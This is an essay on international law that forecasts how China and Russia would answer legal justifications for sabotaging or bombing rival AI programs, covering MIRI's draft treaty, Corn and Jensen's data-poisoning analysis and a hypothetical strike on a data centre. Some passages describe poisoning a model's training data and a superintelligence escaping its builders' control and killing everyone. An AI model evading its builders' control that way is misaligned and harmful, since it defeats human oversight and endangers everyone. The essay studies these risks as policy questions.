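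*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. The treaty invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and would let its members take "Protective Actions", including military attacks on AI hardware.

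The most careful legal analysis, the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), is also the least favourable to an attacker. In it, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They think some cyber sabotage of it could still be lawful, but do not recommend it.

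Brief searches in Chinese, Russian and English found no Chinese or Russian writing on MAIM, though some may exist. The closest result was a Chinese reaction to a different proposal. In September 2026 Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, reported that Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted American agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to strike Chinese data centres. According to Kankan News, Stokes called such an attack a "preventive strike". Most lawyers reject the legality of preventive strikes, but Kankan News did not raise that objection. It said the proposal exposed America's "black hand", and its headline quoted an AI expert who attributed such talk to American anxiety.

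### The claim of imminent danger

An attacker's best legal argument would rest on the causal test of imminence, under which a threat is imminent if the threatened state will have no later chance to defend itself. Hendrycks and Khoja supply most of the factual claims this argument would need. They expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all AI research and improve themselves far faster than people could. Within months or years, the state that controlled them might have weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals could then no longer defend themselves, so their last chance to stop an attack would come before the weapons existed.

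Even the causal test requires an intent to attack, and the argument fails because it does not show one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, but distrust, even if justified, is not evidence that the rival has decided to attack.

China would probably repeat Mi Guojun's objection to Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor, that the reasoning behind it would allow a state to bomb any factory it feared. China could also argue that it and the United States are nearly level, so neither is about to win a monopoly. In Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry says that Chinese companies release their models very close in time to American ones and that some have reached leading levels. An attacker would treat the same statement as a reason to attack, since only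 a program near the frontier is worth attacking.

Russia would also call the attack preventive force, as the Soviet Union did when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Its factual defence would be even simpler, because it could argue that it is unlikely to develop superintelligence first. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, says that Putin "has little chance of obtaining the technology first". Anyone who wanted to bomb a Russian laboratory to prevent Russian dominance would have to rebut that assessment. But Russia would be less convincing than China on the law, because Putin justified invading Ukraine partly by citing threats that had not yet materialised.

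The attacker's best reply is that the Iraqi reactor Israel bombed in 1981 was under international inspection, while no AI program is. The Soviet Union itself cited those inspections at the time as evidence that the reactor was harmless. China and Russia could not give the same assurance about a laboratory closed to foreigners.

This is a fair distinction, but no treaty requires either country to admit inspectors, so keeping them out is not a breach. The secrecy also makes it harder for the attacker to prove its case, because a state that cannot tell how close its rival is cannot show that it has reached its last chance to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing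 service. Analysts can just as easily underestimate a rival. Arnold recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing than American ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" AI programs "in the name of self-preservation". Customary law can change in that way, but China and Russia would object to every such effort, and so would many of the governments that reject force even against imminent attacks.

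### Sabotage below the threshold of force

Corn and Jensen have a stronger argument, because it needs no exception to the ban on force. They consider data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information that an AI system learns from so that the system performs badly. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, so the attacker does not have to claim self-defence.
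2. It is unlawful intervention only if it is coercive, which depends on what the attacker means to achieve.
3. No rule of international law makes sabotage illegal in itself, just as none makes spying illegal in itself.
4. A carefully limited operation might therefore break no rule at all.

They do not think the United States could usually justify such an operation as a countermeasure, because Chinese AI research is not normally a wrong against the United States. The operation would have to be lawful without that justification.

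The second step is the weakest. Corn and Jensen accept that sabotage may be coercive if it is intended to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a "protected prerogative". Whether to develop AI is plainly China's decision. Spoiling a little data to cause a nuisance may be lawful, but it will not stop the program. If the United States sets out to stop the program, it is taking that decision away from China, and the argument that it is not coercing anyone becomes very hard to defend.

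*Attacking Big Data* also omits the rule China would rely on, that any unauthorised entry into its networks violates its sovereignty. The paper's argument works only under something like Britain's minority view that sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyber operations.

Russia's answer is harder to predict because Russia has never defined what counts as a breach in cyberspace. It would probably invoke sovereign equality and non-interference, and use the incident to argue for a binding treaty. It might also blame a Western government and ask for a UN inquiry, as it did over Nord Stream. Russian lawyers know the law is unsettled. Martynova (2025), in *Article 51 and cyberspace*, calls the Charter the cornerstone of the law on force but writes that information technology has created "unprecedented challenges" in applying it.

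An attacker could reply that China and Russia do the same. On 26 August 2026 American authorities announced that they had seized internet domains used to attack critical infrastructure, and blamed a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as lacking evidence (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). If the accusation is true, Beijing is in a poor position to complain about intrusions. But that gives Washington little legal defence, since it treats such intrusions as crimes when it is the victim.

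### The protection of humanity

The case for attacking to protect humanity does not depend on hostile intent. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system would escape its builders' control and kill everyone, including the citizens of the state that built it. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. A government that believed this could argue that destroying a few buildings was a small harm compared with that risk, and that the Charter's drafters cannot have meant to protect a state's right to endanger the species.

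The nearest legal form for this argument is the plea of necessity. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 text on state responsibility, a state can excuse a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm. Necessity might therefore excuse tampering with a laboratory's data, but it is very doubtful that it could excuse bombing the laboratory. Even in the case of tampering, China could argue that its AI program is an essential interest, since it has already listed AI as a domain of its national security.

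Beijing would probably agree about much of the danger but reject an attack as the remedy. A text published by Tsinghua University's security institute, CISS, says that some serious AI risks cannot be "managed by one country alone" and proposes that China and the United States discuss them. In Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning calls AI's cybersecurity risks a common challenge that needs new rules made under the UN. Her colleague Lin Jian asked in August for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua. Bombing a laboratory would be the opposite of what all three recommend.

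China would also suspect the attacker's motive. In the same briefing, Mao accused Britain of putting the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports a similarly hostile response when the head of an American AI company wanted Washington to restrict China's capabilities. If China reacts this way to words, it would be very unlikely to accept a rival's claim to have attacked it for humanity's sake.

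Russia would give much the same answer in harsher language. It told the Security Council in 1999 that no consideration can justify aggression, and in 2025 it dismissed the responsibility to protect as a tool of Western interference. Russia has used humanitarian language about its own wars, but in its letters to the Council it claimed self-defence. It can therefore reject the use of force on humanitarian grounds without contradicting its formal legal position, although few governments would find this convincing.

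The attacker could greatly weaken the charge that it merely wanted to win the AI race if, before attacking, it had stopped its own program, opened its laboratories to inspectors and asked the Security Council to act. If it had kept training its own models, it would have no good answer to that charge. Even a sincere attacker would lack a legal ground, though its attack might be judged illegal but legitimate, as the independent commission on Kosovo judged NATO's intervention there.

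### Enforcing a treaty

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, starting at a level that many current models exceed, and require close monitoring of smaller runs. The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members and other powerful states possibly joining later.

Under Article XII of the draft, a member may take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The version on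 the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the Executive Council must report on its reviews to a conference of the members.

The legal argument is much stronger against a member than against an outsider. A state can consent to an operation on its own territory, and each member would have promised not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. If China were a member, an attacker could argue that China had agreed to this when it signed.

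That answer is not conclusive. Lawyers disagree about whether consent that a government gave years earlier still counts if it objects when an attack is imminent. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Turkey relied on a 1960 treaty with Cyprus when it invaded the island in 1974, and its reading of the treaty is still disputed. China would also argue that the promise did not apply because the action was not "measured" or the evidence was not "credible".

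A state that has not joined the agreement has not consented to its terms, and other states cannot create a right to attack it by signing a treaty among themselves. Scher and colleagues nevertheless apply Article XII to "a Party or a non-Party". To justify attacking a non-party, a state would have to rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter and claim that the danger was imminent, with all the difficulties that claim involves. The non-party has also made no promise not to retaliate.

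The commentary's precedents for an attack would not persuade Beijing or Moscow. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, which no government has admitted to, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which China and Russia condemned, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, to which both also objected. Their most useful precedent for China and Russia is the Security Council's sanctions on Iran. Both countries voted for several rounds of these between 2006 and 2010, so they have accepted collective pressure on a dangerous technology program when the Council controlled that pressure and it did not involve force.

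China would therefore probably refuse to join a treaty with Article XII as it stands. The Executive Council must agree by consensus before inspectors may enter a suspected site, which gives China a veto over inspections at home. But the Council reviews a Protective Action only afterwards, so another member could bomb a Chinese site after China had vetoed an inspection there. China might accept the use of force against third countries if the Security Council had to approve it first.

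Russia has another objection because it can veto a Security Council resolution but would have no guaranteed seat on the Executive Council. An agreement led by Washington and Beijing would look much like the rules made by "a narrow circle of states" that Putin and Xi rejected in May 2026, and Moscow could quote China's own words against it.

The best reply is to ask the Security Council for a resolution that makes the treaty's limits binding on all states and sets out how to enforce them. That would solve the legal problem for states outside the treaty, but it would also give Russia and China the veto that Article XII tries to avoid.

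The table lists the likely answers. "Stated position" means the government has taken the same view of a comparable act or of the general rule, and "past practice" means it has responded this way before. Either kind of answer is still a forecast when applied to an attack on an AI program.

| Claim | Probable Chinese answer | Probable Russian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | This is preventive force, which the Charter forbids (stated position) | This is preventive force (stated position), and Russia is far from a decisive lead (inference) |
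| Sabotage below force | Unauthorised entry violates sovereignty, whatever the damage (stated position) | A Western government is to blame, and the UN should investigate (past practice) |
| Protection of humanity | States should manage the risk together (stated position), and the attacker wants to hold China back (inference) | Humanitarian language is a cover for aggression (stated position) |
| Treaty, against a member | The attack fell outside what China agreed to (inference) | The attack fell outside what Russia agreed to (inference) |
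| Treaty, against an outsider | China never consented (inference) | A few states may not make rules for the rest (stated position) |

### An open strike on a data centre

Suppose the United States destroys a commercial data centre in Guizhou, in south-western China, and kills eleven technicians. The US government announces the strike within the hour and claims self-defence, saying that the company was about to hand its research over to AI systems. It warns that it will strike again if the company rebuilds.

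China would condemn the attack within hours as a violation of its sovereignty. It called the 1999 bombing of its embassy "a crime of war", and in 2026 it joined Russia in describing the attack on Iran as "military aggression". It would be unlikely to use milder words about an attack on its own soil. It would also demand an emergency meeting of the Security Council, as it did in 1999. The United States would veto any condemnation, so China would probably turn to the General Assembly, as Ukraine's supporters did in 2022.

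Whether China called a strike on its AI program an "armed attack" would help show how it meant to respond. It did not use the term in 1999, when the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade and said the bombing was a mistake. Almost any lawyer would accept the term for a deliberate, acknowledged strike that killed people on Chinese territory. On the day it invaded Vietnam in 1979, China sent the Security Council a letter citing Article 51, which recognizes the right of self-defense against an armed attack. A similar letter after a strike would suggest that China was preparing to use force. If it only reserved the right to take further measures, as it did in 1999, it would more likely be keeping its options open.

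The strike would also start an international armed conflict, as Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain did, according to Just Security. Besides showing that it had a right to use force, Washington would then have to show that the centre was a military objective, and a contract with the Chinese armed forces would not be enough to make it one.

Economic retaliation would begin at once and be easy to justify. China could stop rare earth exports, cancel talks and seize American assets. The commerce ministry has already promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harms China's interests, and it was referring only to sanctions on AI companies.

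China would probably use some force as well. The American warning of further strikes would help it show that force was necessary, and a proportionate response could include attacks on the ships or bases that had launched the missiles. China has said in its doctrine that it will "surely" counterattack, and the public would expect it to. This forecast could be wrong, because China has not had to respond to an open attack on this scale by a stronger nuclear power. Delaney also observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that many of China's past "final warnings" came to little. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would still apply.

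If the data centre were near Moscow, Russia would also write to the Security Council under Article 51 and call the strike aggression. Losing one commercial site would probably not meet Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons, but officials would hint that it might. Russia seems more likely to retaliate with conventional missiles or sabotage.

### Unexplained damage to a training run

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou spends four months training a model that turns out to be useless. Engineers find that somebody has altered some of the training data. Nobody is hurt, the chips still work, and no government claims responsibility.

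Beijing might say nothing at first. The laboratory would not want its investors to know, and the security services would want to find out how the intruder got in. China accused the US National Security Agency of stealing from the National Time Service Center more than three years after the alleged thefts began, and it has kept using the case. According to Feng, when Washington announced its domain seizures in August 2026, Lin Jian brought up the time centre and complained that the United States had never responded. Beijing could likewise hold back the Hangzhou incident and publish it when it needed a reply to an American accusation.

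China would probably not go to the Security Council. Iran did not claim self-defence there even over Stuxnet, which did far more damage than such sabotage would. When China did respond, it would most likely allege a cyberattack and a violation of sovereignty rather than an armed attack. Corn and Jensen might find no breach of international law at all, depending on what the saboteur intended.

China could take countermeasures against sabotage only if it knew which state was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur, but the victim's lawful options depend almost entirely on that identification. Models also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake the effects of a badly prepared dataset for it.

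China would be very unlikely to respond to a single incident with open force. Secret retaliation against an American laboratory is easier to imagine, because China would not have to prove anything. A string of incidents would be more dangerous, since China could cite them together to justify force, as it did with border clashes in 1962 and 1979. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025) rates the risk of war as high if states restrain AI by threatening to sabotage one another.

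Moscow would be more likely than Beijing to speak early. After the Nord Stream explosions, it blamed Washington and London long before any investigation had finished. If a training run were spoiled, it would probably open a criminal case and accuse a Western intelligence service. It might again propose an international inquiry at the UN Security Council, but most members abstained last time, even though the damage was far greater and clearly deliberate.

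### The same argument against an American program

Most writing about MAIM assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the one tempted to attack. Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent), China will then attack the American program and delay it by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The figures are Delaney's judgment, but Delaney does not treat a Chinese attack as far-fetched.

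China's legal case for attacking an American AI program would be somewhat better than an American case for attacking China's. The United States has said in its chip rules that it wants to maintain "technological superiority", and it attacked Iran and seized Venezuela's president in the first months of 2026. Beijing could cite this as evidence that an American government with a decisive lead would use it. It could also quote the letter in which the United States told the Security Council that decades of hostility are relevant to whether a threat is imminent. None of this would show that Washington had decided to attack China.

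China's own texts would be a serious obstacle to justifying a preventive attack on an American AI program. In 1981 China called the reasoning behind such attacks "gangster logic", and in May 2026 it joined Russia in condemning preemptive and preventive missile strikes. It also says publicly that it will not attack unless it is attacked. Its military textbook allows a first shot at the tactical level only if the enemy has violated China's sovereignty and territorial integrity, which a laboratory in California would not have done. Cyber sabotage would breach the rule against unauthorised entry that China published in 2021. China would find it much easier to sabotage the program secretly and deny it than to defend an attack in public.

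Russia would have fewer scruples about making the argument. It signed or inherited most of the same commitments, but Putin has told Russians that a threat that may last "forever" is a matter of life and death, and Medvedev has defended a "preemptive" decision to neutralise a future nuclear threat from Ukraine. Russia also has more to gain from an attack because, as Delaney points out, it cannot compete in AI by other means, unlike China. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' programs or stealing their best models.

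If the United States attacked their AI programs, China and Russia would answer that they had not carried out an armed attack, that they were free to develop what they liked, and that fear of a rival's future power is not a legal ground for using force. The United States would say the same if its own laboratories were attacked, but it would find these arguments hard to use if it had already rejected them to justify a strike on a Chinese laboratory.
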